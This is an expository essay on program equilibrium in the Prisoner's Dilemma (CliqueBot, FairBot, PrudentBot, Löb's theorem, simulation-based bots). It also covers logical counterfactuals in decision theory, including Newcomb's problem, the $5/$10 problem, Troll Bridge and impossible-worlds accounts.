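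These theorems concern methods that must work for every program. For any particular D, a tiny program can give the right answers by listing them, such as "refuse" on heads and "pay" on tails. The difficulty is knowing that the list matches D's outputs. Omega can know D("tails") without running D if D's text allows a short proof of that output, as the text of the "return 42" program does, but it cannot count on finding such a proof for every agent.

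### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have studied programs that predict one another. The usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
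|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting always earns a player one point more, so two players who each act on this end up with 1 each instead of 2.

In a program game, each player submits a program, which receives the other program's text as input and chooses C or D. AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an interview with a researcher in the field, dates the idea to about 1984 and says people reinvented it several times. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither player could gain by submitting a different program.

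The earliest solution was a program now known as CliqueBot, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two CliqueBots cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits any other program faces defection and earns at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. CliqueBot doesn't need to run its opponent, because identical programs assign the same value to the same input. Tennenholtz used this kind of text comparison to show that players in program games can sustain any payoffs they could reach by choosing independently, provided that each gets at least as much as the others could hold them down to.

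But matching source code is fragile. An extra space in one copy is enough to make both programs defect. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that two economists' papers proposed CliqueBot independently, one in BASIC and the other as a mathematical formula, so their programs would have defected against each other. Searching the opponent's text for particular words is no safer. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs did this, and he thinks the winner contained the right words and defected anyway.

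### FairBot and Löb's theorem

A better program would respond to what its opponent does, however the opponent is written. The obvious method is to run the opponent and copy its move, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither program finishes.

FairBot instead looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. As long as PA proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. What two FairBots do against each other is less obvious. They cooperate if both find proofs and defect if neither does, and both outcomes look consistent.

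A proof in PA is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. Since a proof is a finite text, a number can code it, just as a number codes the record of a run in Kleene's normal form. Logicians write □φ for the arithmetical sentence "some number codes a proof of φ". In 1955 Martin Löb proved the following:

> If PA proves □φ → φ, then PA proves φ.

The arrow means "if … then". Critch uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, to show why it would be harmful for PA to prove that whatever it proves is true. If PA could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it would also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

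The reason is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose PA does not prove φ. Then adding "not φ" to PA as an axiom causes no contradiction. If PA proved □φ → φ, the enlarged system would prove "not □φ", the statement that PA does not prove φ. But this statement is equivalent to the enlarged system's consistency, so by Gödel's theorem the enlarged system cannot prove it.

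LaVictoire and colleagues derive in five lines that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even if they are written in different programming languages. In the derivation, A is the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", B is the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first", and ∧ means "and".

| Line | PA proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □B → A, and □A → B | Each FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the other does |
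| 2 | (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B) | Combines the two halves of line 1 |
| 3 | □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B) | A proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each part |
| 4 | □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B) | Joins line 3 to line 2 |
| 5 | A ∧ B | Löb's theorem applied to line 4 |

So PA proves that both programs cooperate. Each FairBot finds a proof about the other and cooperates without running the other. By the test above, the derivation isn't a run of either program, because it contains no trace of the many failed proofs that a FairBot would examine first. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, explains that there is no endless regress because PA verifies a single fact about the pair, rather than following one program's reasoning about the other's reasoning, and so on. The fact is that if a proof of mutual cooperation exists, both programs will find it and cooperate.

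### PrudentBot and an input the opponent never receives

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, even though FairBot could safely defect and earn 3. LaVictoire and colleagues consider this a mistake and designed PrudentBot to avoid it. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

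The second condition concerns an input that the opponent doesn't receive, because the opponent is playing PrudentBot. So PrudentBot bases its move on a value that might never be produced, as Omega does when the coin lands heads. PrudentBot needs only the opponent's text to do this, not an imaginary match against DefectBot.

PrudentBot needs stronger axioms for this condition. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To prove that no such proof exists, PrudentBot must assume that PA is consistent, which PA itself cannot prove. With this assumption, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against CooperateBot.

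### Proofs of limited length

FairBot as described isn't an ordinary program, because its search through all possible proofs would never end if there were no proof to find. LaVictoire and colleagues treat it as an idealised agent that can consult an oracle about what is provable. Critch considers a version that a computer could run, FairBot_k, which searches only proofs of fewer than k characters and defects if it finds none.

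Two such programs cooperate if k is large enough, although they seem certain to defect because each waits for a proof that the other will cooperate. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the programs would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. Critch proves the result with a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose a system proves, for every k, that a statement p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, the system also proves p(k) itself for every k above some threshold.

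This makes FairBot possible in principle but not practical. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^170 texts of 100 characters, too many to check. Some results for idealised agents also don't automatically carry over to bounded ones. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote that all their methods have bounded versions. But *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz and colleagues, 2014), a companion paper, notes in its 2021 revision that bounded analogues of its results had not yet been proved.

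*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) settles one of the open cases for a specific proof system. FairBot_k, which the paper calls DupocBot, defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. The proof system treats the names of the two moves, C (cooperate) and D (defect), symmetrically, so swapping them throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also turns each program into the other, so they must make opposite moves when they meet. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever k is. Duclaux and colleagues also checked the argument in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

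Two DupocBots with a large k prove that they cooperate, so by the same exchange two CupodBots prove that they defect. Both pairs take the action they were searching for a proof of, so Löb's theorem doesn't inherently lead to cooperation.

Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that see only partial information about their opponent. If each player can always change what their program does without changing what the opponent sees, the stable outcomes are the same as in the ordinary game, so both players defect. A forecast from partial information can support cooperation only if that information would have been different had the program behaved differently.

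### Simulation that stops at random

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returned to simulation and found a simple way to end the regress. His program cooperates with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent's program playing against it and copies the opponent's move. He compares it to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

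When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. Each call has a probability ε of cooperating immediately, which ends the chain, and every earlier call then copies that cooperation. With ε = 0.05, the chain averages 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 calls, including the first, and has about a 5% chance of exceeding 60. The players always cooperate and earn 2 each. A player who submits DefectBot instead does worse, averaging 0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10.

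FairBot needs a proof about its opponent, and that proof may be impossible to find if the opponent is a large neural network. Oesterheld's program only needs to run the opponent. Duclaux and colleagues call simulation and provability "two sides of the same coin", because a successful simulation is a proof of what a program does. But a proof can exist where simulation fails, since two FairBots can prove what they will do even though two programs that simply simulated each other would never finish.

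*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that the simulating program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, and that this pair is also an equilibrium. To let PA reason about a program that uses chance, the appendix treats the program as deterministic and gives it an endless string of random bits as an extra input, which plays the same role as a seed.

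With three players, random stopping is no longer enough. Suppose each program cooperates outright with probability 0.05 and otherwise simulates both of the others. Each call then starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the process has only about a 5% chance of finishing. Cooper and colleagues solve this with a shared list of random numbers. Each program counts the entries before the first one below ε and treats this count as its round in an imaginary repeated game. It then removes the beginning of the list and simulates every program with the rest, which puts them all in earlier rounds, so the simulations end when the rounds run out. If the programs store results instead of recalculating them, the expected running time is also finite.

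Simulating programs can reach practically every outcome that Tennenholtz reached by comparing texts, but only with the shared list, because without it they cannot coordinate a punishment. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with three pirates, who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. The second and third pirates can stop the first from profiting by defecting, but only if both hire a lawyer. If the first pirate defects at random three-quarters of the time, each of the others independently detects the defection at most three-quarters of the time. They therefore often fail to act together, and the first pirate averages more than 10.6 pieces.

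*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends Oesterheld's approach to players who have private information. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as "approximate interpreters" of the other player's code. An approximate reading may be the only practical option for complicated programs, but unlike a proof it can be wrong, and an opponent could write code designed to cause such errors.

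### When the agent can simulate its predictor

So far, an agent has usually done better when it could predict more. But in Newcomb's problem, an agent can do worse if it has enough computing power to simulate the predictor.

Suppose the predictor thinks about the agent for a minute, then fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. The agent's computer is fast enough to simulate that minute of thought before the agent chooses, so the agent learns the forecast and knows what is in the box. Taking both boxes is now worth exactly $1,000 more than taking one, so the agent takes both. The predictor can foresee this without repeating the simulation, because an agent of this kind takes both boxes whatever the forecast is. It therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent gets $1,000. A slower agent that couldn't work out the forecast might reason that an accurate predictor's forecast will match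 its choice, take one box and get $1,000,000.

The programmer Vladimir Slepnev devised a formal version. Related models use two sets of axioms, Peano arithmetic (PA) and the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC), which are stronger and can prove that PA is sound. The agent first searches for a proof that one of its actions leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000. It takes the first action for which it finds a proof.

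| What the agent can search | What the predictor can search | Agent's choice | Agent's winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | All PA proofs | One box | $1,000,000 |
| All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a fixed length | Both boxes | $1,000 |

In the first row, the agent cannot carry out the predictor's unlimited search. But it can prove that the predictor will find a proof of one-boxing if and only if the agent takes one box, so taking one box leads to $1,000,000. In the second row, the predictor's search is finite, so its forecast is an arithmetic fact that the agent can prove from its axioms. Whichever forecast it is, the agent finds that taking both boxes pays more (leaving aside misleading proofs about its own action). The predictor can prove all of this quickly, so it leaves the box empty.

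The rows differ in their axioms as well as in computing power, so the formal result doesn't show that computing power alone explains the worse outcome. In the second row, the agent also cannot prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. Someone could argue that an agent with no reason to trust its predictor is right to take both boxes.

An agent with more computing power than its predictor could also make every forecast wrong by simulating the predictor and doing the opposite, like the procedure that defeats the forecaster Q. That would earn it $1,001,000 if the predictor forecast one box, but a predictor that cannot determine what the agent will do has no reason to put the million in the box. To get the million reliably, the agent has to decide to take one box before it runs the simulation, and then ignore the result. An updateless agent likewise ignores the result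 of a coin toss, but this agent must ignore the result of a calculation, and it must know which calculations to ignore before doing them.

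## Supposing that a program returns something it does not return

A predictor only has to find out what a program returns, but an agent running the program has to compare several options, even though the program will return only one of them.

Two questions about program D are easy to confuse. The first is what D would return on "tails" if somebody ran it. This run doesn't take place but could, and on a sound machine D would return "pay". The second is what would happen if D returned "refuse" on "tails". D's rules don't assign that value, so the supposition is mathematically false. Decision theorists call such a supposition a logical counterfactual, and philosophers call it a counterpossible.

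Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, explains why a deciding agent needs the second question. Let f be a deterministic decision procedure that always finds the best action, and suppose that in situation x the best action is b. Then f(x) = b. But to find out that b is best, an agent using f has to compare it with some other action c by asking what would happen if f(x) = c, even though f(x) = c is impossible. The agent can ask this because it doesn't yet know that c is impossible and both actions seem open to it, but its ignorance doesn't tell it what would happen if f(x) = c.

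A Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies of one program, Twin, shows which conditionals the agent needs. Each copy knows that the other has the same text and input. As in the program games, each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose that Twin in fact returns "cooperate". This is a sensible choice if the true conditional is "if Twin returned 'defect', this copy would get 1" rather than "if Twin returned 'defect', this copy would get 3".

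### Why the standard account makes both sentences true

Lewis tests a conditional in the closest possible worlds where its "if" part is true. There is no possible world where Twin's rules assign "defect" to this input, so no world can make the conditional false, whatever its "then" part is. Stalnaker reaches the same result by adding an "absurd world" in which every sentence is true. It follows that if Twin returned "defect", this copy would get 1, and would also get 3 and every other amount, so an agent would have no single payoff to compare with 2.

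In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz finds support for this result in how mathematicians reason. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and derive a larger one, accepting whatever follows from the supposition, even a contradiction. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so this standard also implies that the second box in Newcomb's problem would contain a round square if functional decision theory recommended taking both boxes.

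In other cases, people do seem to distinguish between counterpossibles. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. We can imagine how internet encryption would fail if P = NP were true, and that conditional would still seem right after a proof that P and NP differ.

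The philosopher Timothy Williamson defends the standard account and explains such judgments as errors. He may be right about English, but Twin would still need some way to compare cooperating with defecting.

### Forcing the program's output

Functional decision theory uses the same kind of intervention as a causal model, but on a different variable. Yudkowsky and Soares force a variable that stands for the output of the agent's decision procedure:

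> FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

P contains the agent's probabilities, G is a graph of what depends on what, and x is the agent's observation. V is the value of the outcome, and E means "expected value". On the left, FDT(P, G, x) is the action that the calculation returns. Inside the brackets, the same expression only names a variable in the agent's model, and "do" sets that variable to each action in turn. The model therefore includes a variable for the result of the calculation in progress. This is harmless because the agent can name the variable without knowing its value.

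Causal decision theory forces a variable for the agent's physical act instead. The two theories then disagree about Twin.

| Theory | What it forces | What the other copy does | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | This copy's act | Cooperates with a fixed probability p | 2p | 2p + 1 |
| Functional | Twin's output | The same as this copy | 2 | 1 |

A causal decision theorist can avoid supposing anything impossible by supposing that a fault makes one copy of Twin defect, even though Twin's rules require it to cooperate. The other copy would still cooperate, so defecting would yield 3. Functional decision theorists think this is the wrong comparison, because two copies that work correctly cannot act differently.

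The functional row is easy to calculate because the graph already has arrows from Twin's output to both copies' moves. Yudkowsky and Soares would have preferred an operator that could update an agent's probabilities on any mathematical sentence, true or false. Such an operator could calculate how likely the Riemann hypothesis would be if the twin prime conjecture were false. They did not know how to define one, so their formula takes the graph as given.

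Nobody has a general method for drawing this graph. Suppose the opponent makes the same move as Twin 80% of the time and the opposite move otherwise. If the graph has an arrow from Twin's output to the opponent's move, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is better whenever the moves match more than 75% of the time. But Soares and Fallenstein ask how the agent would know to include that arrow. The opponent's program might be disguised or written in another programming language. It might also correlate with Twin without referring to Twin.

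Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a case in which an extra arrow would cost money. A house may have termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor who knows whether it does will ask the owner for $1,000 in a letter, but only in two situations:

- there are no termites, and the owner would pay on receiving the letter;
- there are termites, and the owner would not pay on receiving it.

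An owner who receives the letter and pays can be confident that the house is sound, so evidential decision theory recommends paying. In the functional graph, the owner's output affects whether the letter arrives but not whether there are termites. Owners who would pay get letters when their houses are sound and lose $1,000 each time, while owners who would refuse get letters when their houses are infested and pay nothing. Both groups have termites equally often, so functional decision theory recommends refusing. If the graph had an arrow from the owner's output to the termites, the theory would recommend paying.

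It is also unclear which of a program's other outputs should change. Schwarz asks whether we can hold the theory's outputs for other problems fixed when we suppose that it gives a different output for one problem. If we can't, an agent might choose an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

In another of Schwarz's examples, a person would be miserable with children, and their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory's output were "no children", the father would probably have had none, and the person would not exist. The theory therefore recommends having children and being miserable. A commenter objected that the story becomes inconsistent if every generation reasons in the same way and always reaches the same decision. Schwarz replied that he had meant the link to be only probable. I think the example is a fair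 objection, but besides the arrow to the father, it depends on the theory requiring the person to disregard the fact that they already exist. A defender could keep the arrow and drop that requirement.

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that drawing the graph is perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. But we learn which way causal arrows point by changing things and seeing what happens, and no experiment can make Twin return "defect", because editing Twin's text would give us a different program to test.

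### Acting on what an agent can prove

Proofs can replace the graph. Let E be a program that describes the whole situation, including the agent, and returns the agent's payoff. A proof of "if Twin returns 'cooperate', E returns 2" shows what follows from cooperating without requiring anyone to find the copies of Twin first.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that searches for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA). Like the proof-searching agent in Newcomb's problem, it starts with the best payoff and works down, trying each action in turn for each payoff. Twin would look first for a proof that some action gives it 3. There isn't one, because the other copy always makes the same move. It would then find a proof that cooperating gives it 2, and cooperate.

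This is more fragile than it looks, because in arithmetic "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If PA could prove that Twin doesn't defect, it could also prove "if Twin defects, then Twin gets 3".

#### The $5 and $10 problem

An agent may take a $5 note or a $10 note, and it gets whichever it takes. It searches all proofs up to some large length for one showing that the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let L be the following sentence:

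> If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0.

L looks obviously false, but PA can prove it.

| Step | Claim | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suppose PA proves L | Assumption |
| 2 | The agent takes the $5 | It finds a proof that the $5 pays more |
| 3 | The first half of L is true | The agent gets $5 |
| 4 | The second half of L is true | The agent does not take the $10 |
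| 5 | If PA proves L, then L is true | Steps 1 to 4 |
| 6 | PA proves L | Löb's theorem applied to step 5 |

PA can carry out the first five steps itself, as Löb's theorem requires. (Because the search has a limit, a strict proof uses Critch's version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.) So the agent finds a proof of L and takes the $5. L is then true, and nothing later reveals a mistake, because the agent never takes the $10.

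Soares and Fallenstein's agent avoids the trap by looking for the best payoff first. Suppose PA proved that this agent does not take the $5. Then PA would also prove that taking the $5 pays $10, since a false condition implies anything. If the agent considered the $5 before the $10, it would find this proof and take the $5, so PA would have proved something false. This cannot happen as long as PA proves only truths, so the agent finds the genuine proof that taking the $10 pays $10, and takes the $10.

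The method works for an agent reasoning about itself but can fail when used to evaluate another program. Suppose a program always chooses "low", although "high" would yield 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. PA easily proves that the program does not choose "medium", and therefore also proves that "medium" would yield 3. If the method checks "medium" before "high", it selects "medium" as the best option.

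#### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Other proof-based agents follow an explicit rule, often called "playing chicken with the universe". Before comparing payoffs, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some particular action. If it finds one, it takes that action at once.

The rule may seem perverse, but its purpose is to ensure that the agent never has to use it. If PA proved that the agent would not take the $10, the agent would take the $10, and PA would have proved something false. So if PA is sound, the agent finds no such proof, and it has no false condition from which to derive absurd payoffs. (The search for these proofs must go slightly further than the search for payoffs.)

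The rule also blocks the derivation of L. At step 2, PA can no longer prove that the agent takes the $5, because the agent might have found a proof that it does not take the $10 and then taken the $10. To rule this out, PA would have to prove its own consistency, which it cannot do. If Twin uses the rule, it finds no proof that it will not defect, proves that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1, and cooperates.

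#### Troll Bridge

The rule itself causes trouble in the Troll Bridge problem. An agent can stay where it is, which is worth 0, or cross a bridge, which is worth 10 if the bridge holds. If the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, a troll under the bridge blows it up, and the agent gets −10. PA is consistent, so crossing would be safe.

Let Q be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", and suppose PA proves Q. Crossing now looks worse than staying, so the agent stays unless it has found a proof that it will not cross, in which case the rule makes it cross. But PA proves the result of any computation that finishes, so it also proves that the agent crosses. PA is then inconsistent, and the troll blows up the bridge. Q is therefore true whenever PA proves it. By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q.

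The agent therefore stays and gets 0, although the bridge would have held. It stays because it has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion, not just out of caution about whether PA is consistent. Q is true only because the agent doesn't cross.

Whether PA is consistent doesn't depend on whether anyone crosses a bridge. I am therefore unpersuaded by the defense that the agent crosses only if its own reasoning has broken down, and so is right to expect the worst if it crosses. A better response is to let an agent accept Q as an ordinary "if … then" sentence without accepting that the bridge would blow up if it crossed. The agent would treat its beliefs about what would happen as basic, instead of deriving them from what it can prove. It could then cross, but we would still need to explain where those beliefs should come from.

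### Impossible worlds

Philosophers have tried to explain such beliefs by adding impossible worlds to the possible ones. These are descriptions of how things could not be, and in some of them Twin returns "defect". A conditional about what would happen if Twin returned "defect" can then be false, because there are worlds in which to test it.

Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues that mathematics already relies on conditionals of this kind. His examples come from relative computability theory, which studies what we could solve if we could solve something else. No algorithm can decide which sentences of predicate logic are valid, which programs halt, or which sentences of arithmetic are true. Yet specialists accept the first of these claims and reject the second:

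- If an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could also decide halting.
- If an algorithm could decide validity, an algorithm could also decide arithmetical truth.

Computability theorists use oracle machines, imaginary computers connected to a store of correct answers to one problem. Such a machine can turn answers about validity into answers about halting, but not into answers about arithmetical truth. Theorists therefore accept that if there were an algorithm for validity, there would be one for halting, but they reject the corresponding conditional about arithmetical truth. Jenny argues that both conditionals suppose something impossible, because algorithms are abstract objects, and an abstract object that does not exist could not have existed. If every conditional of this kind were true, each undecidable problem would be reducible to every other, and the field would have no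 differences between them to study. Jenny thinks that philosophers should give up the theory of conditionals that has this result rather than reject an established science.

One could reply that mathematicians can talk about oracle machines and leave out the conditionals. Jenny answers that oracle machines model an idea people already had, namely that solving one problem would give us a solution to another. We still need that idea to say what the machines model.

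This is a good argument against treating all counterpossibles alike, but it helps less with Twin than it seems to. When we suppose that an algorithm could decide validity, the valid sentences stay the same and the oracle gives correct answers about them. But supposing that Twin returns "defect" changes the answer itself, and we can't learn from any set of correct answers what else would change with it.

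Jenny orders his impossible worlds by similarity, using the mathematics of relative computability. For Twin, we would have to decide which of these worlds is more like ours:

| Impossible world | This copy | The other copy | This copy's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twin's output changes everywhere | Defects | Defects | 1 |
| Twin's output changes in one copy only | Defects | Cooperates | 3 |

The first world keeps the principle that identical programs return identical values, while the second changes fewer events. Since cooperating yields 2, Twin should cooperate if the first world is closer and defect if the second is. Soares and Levinstein insist that on any correct theory, copies must change together. That is a reasonable requirement for a decision theory, but it builds the answer into the ordering of worlds instead of deriving it from that ordering.

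#### Changing what the words mean

In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek favours an account that doesn't need impossible worlds. On his view, someone who supposes a mathematical impossibility temporarily changes the interpretation of the words. To test a counterpossible, we look for other interpretations under which its first part is true and see whether its second part is also true. Kocurek and Ethan Jerzak have shown that this gives the same logic as impossible worlds for simple languages, although the two approaches differ for richer ones.

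The account also answers one of Schwarz's worries. After supposing that Twin returns "defect", an agent presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that Twin returns "cooperate". The agent would then be certain of statements that contradict each other, which the standard axioms of probability forbid. Kocurek replies that we have to distinguish the agent's use of "not" from the theorist's. Under the supposition, the agent can give probability 1 to both a sentence and what it calls its negation, while the theorist's probabilities obey the usual axioms.

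We can apply the account to Twin by letting the name "Twin" stand for a similar program that returns "defect". If both copies go by that name, both defect. But if the opponent's program has another name, we could reinterpret "Twin" and leave the opponent's program unchanged. Kocurek accepts that there are vastly many interpretations and that context determines which are reasonable. He suggests that an artificial agent might learn from experience which ones lead to good results. That could be useful in practice, but it would not explain why those interpretations lead to good results.

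### Supposing something possible instead

Kocurek, a causal decision theorist, doubts that most agents need counterpossibles. The supposition "my decision procedure returns 'defect'" is impossible if "my decision procedure" is another name for Twin, but possible if it means "whatever procedure I use", since the agent could have used another one. Few people know exactly how they make decisions, so the second reading suits them better. The first is hard to avoid for an agent that is certain it would run the same program whatever it chose, as an artificial agent that knows its source code might be.

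Schwarz had suggested something similar. He sees no reason why an agent shouldn't suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is an ordinary possibility because there could be agents of that kind. They might not follow functional decision theory, but he doesn't think that matters. (He offers this as a better way to state the theory, not as a reason to accept it.)

Yudkowsky and Soares had already rejected a variant in which an agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has forecast the output of the agent's actual function. If the agent imagines using another function, it must also imagine that everyone who predicted the old function predicted the new one instead. They think this brings back the original difficulty.

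Schwarz can reply that ordinary facts often supply the link. A predictor who studied a different kind of agent would have made a different forecast. If a factory installed Twin on both machines from one master file, a different file would have changed both. Under this kind of supposition, Twin gets 1 by defecting and 2 by cooperating.

This reply does not cover copies that match by chance. Suppose two programmers who have never heard of each other both write Twin. If one had written something else, the other would still have written Twin, and a lone defector would get 3. Schwarz's supposition therefore favours cooperating with a copy from the same factory and defecting against one that is identical by chance. Functional decision theory recommends cooperating in both cases. An agent that knows the two texts are identical also knows that it will never actually get the 3, though I can see the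 appeal of treating the cases differently.

#### No fact about what would have happened

Counterfactual nonrealism is the more radical position that there is no fact about what would have happened if an agent had acted otherwise. There are only the actions it takes and the observations it makes. While the agent deliberates, it doesn't know what it will do, so it can use "if I do this, I get that" as a plain "if … then" sentence. Twin can work out that it gets 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects, and then cooperate. Afterwards, every sentence that begins "if Twin defects" is trivially true, but Twin no longer needs those sentences to make its decision.

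The nonrealist view fits the proof-based agents well, and it shares their problems with misleading proofs. It also makes it hard for one agent to criticise another. Once an onlooker has worked out that the agent takes the $5, the onlooker can't say anything informative about what would have happened if the agent had taken the $10. A nonrealist could reply that we should judge the choice by what the agent knew at the time. We usually judge people's decisions this way, but it excuses the agent that took the $5, because that agent had a proof that taking the $10 would yield nothing.

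A nonrealist can still say what Omega predicts in the counterfactual mugging when the coin lands heads, even if there are no facts about what would have happened on tails. Omega predicts the value of D("tails"), which is the same however the coin lands. The nonrealist can accept that D("tails") = "pay" and deny only that there is a fact about what would have happened if D had returned "refuse".

#### A different choice means different source code

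Another proposal keeps counterfactuals but changes the agent's source code along with its choice. Suppose a robot reads its own code, A, turns left, and later wonders what would have happened if it had turned right. Code A could not have returned "right" after those observations, so the robot would have had some other code, B, and would have read B instead of A. Nothing in this story is impossible. The robot only has to accept that what it reads about itself depends on its policy, even though it reads its code before it acts.

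A world where the robot has different code may also differ in other ways, which can mislead the robot. Suppose turning left has given a reward of 10 a thousand times, and turning right would give 5. To evaluate turning right, the robot imagines a world in which its code turns right despite that record. Perhaps someone would write such code only in a world where turning right usually gives 100. The robot would then expect 100, turn right, and get 5.

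Defenders reply that if a robot built to maximise its reward turned right here, it would be more reasonable to conclude that it was not quite a maximiser than that maximising had led to the worse option. They can also keep the change small by imagining a program exactly like A except that it turns right in this one situation. That avoids the strange worlds, but it leaves open who wrote the exception and whether the same person also wrote it into the other copies. In Twin, defecting yields 1 or 3 depending on whether the other copy has the exception too.

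#### Forgetting what one knows

Leong begins the general account in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* with "raw counterfactuals", which are consistent alternatives to our model of the world. "What if f(x) were b?" is then an informal way of asking about a different function f′ that resembles f but has f′(x) = b. We put f′ in place of f, and also in every process linked to f.

Often an agent knows so much that only one alternative is consistent with its knowledge. If it knows that it always takes the larger sum, it can only take the $10, so it has nothing to compare. Leong solves this, as with the transparent boxes, by erasing some of the agent's knowledge. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected winnings are 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0. It never has to consider a maximiser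 that takes the smaller sum, so no misleading proof arises. Leong regards the rule that an agent should do what it has proved it will not do as a trick for making it act as though it had forgotten.

We can treat Twin in the same way. Let each copy defect independently with the same unknown probability p. A copy then gets

> 2(1 − p)² + 3p(1 − p) + p² = 2 − p,

which is highest when both copies always cooperate.

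Forgetting too much can cause trouble. Suppose an agent faces the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes and then gets a second choice. That choice is between $1,000 and $2,000 if it took one box, and between $0 and $10 million if it took both. To evaluate the first choice, the agent has to know that it will choose well in the second. Leong therefore treats each combination of the three choices as a single policy and compares the policies. Taking both boxes and then the $10 million is easily the best.

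The main difficulty is deciding what to erase. If we erase both copies' moves from Twin but keep the fact that the copies are the same, defecting yields 1. If we erase that fact but keep the fact that the other copy cooperates, defecting yields 3. Both choices give consistent alternatives, so consistency alone cannot determine what to erase. Leong says that f′ must resemble f in certain ways but does not yet say which.

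Leong would reply that such links partly depend on what an agent knows. In one of Leong's examples, a predictor knows that each of two people will choose A if told either "the other person will choose A" or "the other person will choose the same as you". Someone who hears the first statement should treat the other's choice as fixed, and someone who hears the second should treat it as linked to their own. The predictor could tell one person the first statement and the other person the second.

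This works well for a programmer who is about to install one program on two machines and hasn't decided what it should return. The programmer knows that the machines' moves will match but doesn't know what they will be, so there is no such knowledge to set aside. Twin's case is harder if it has read its own code and has time to work out what both copies will do, because it must then choose which of these facts to set aside.
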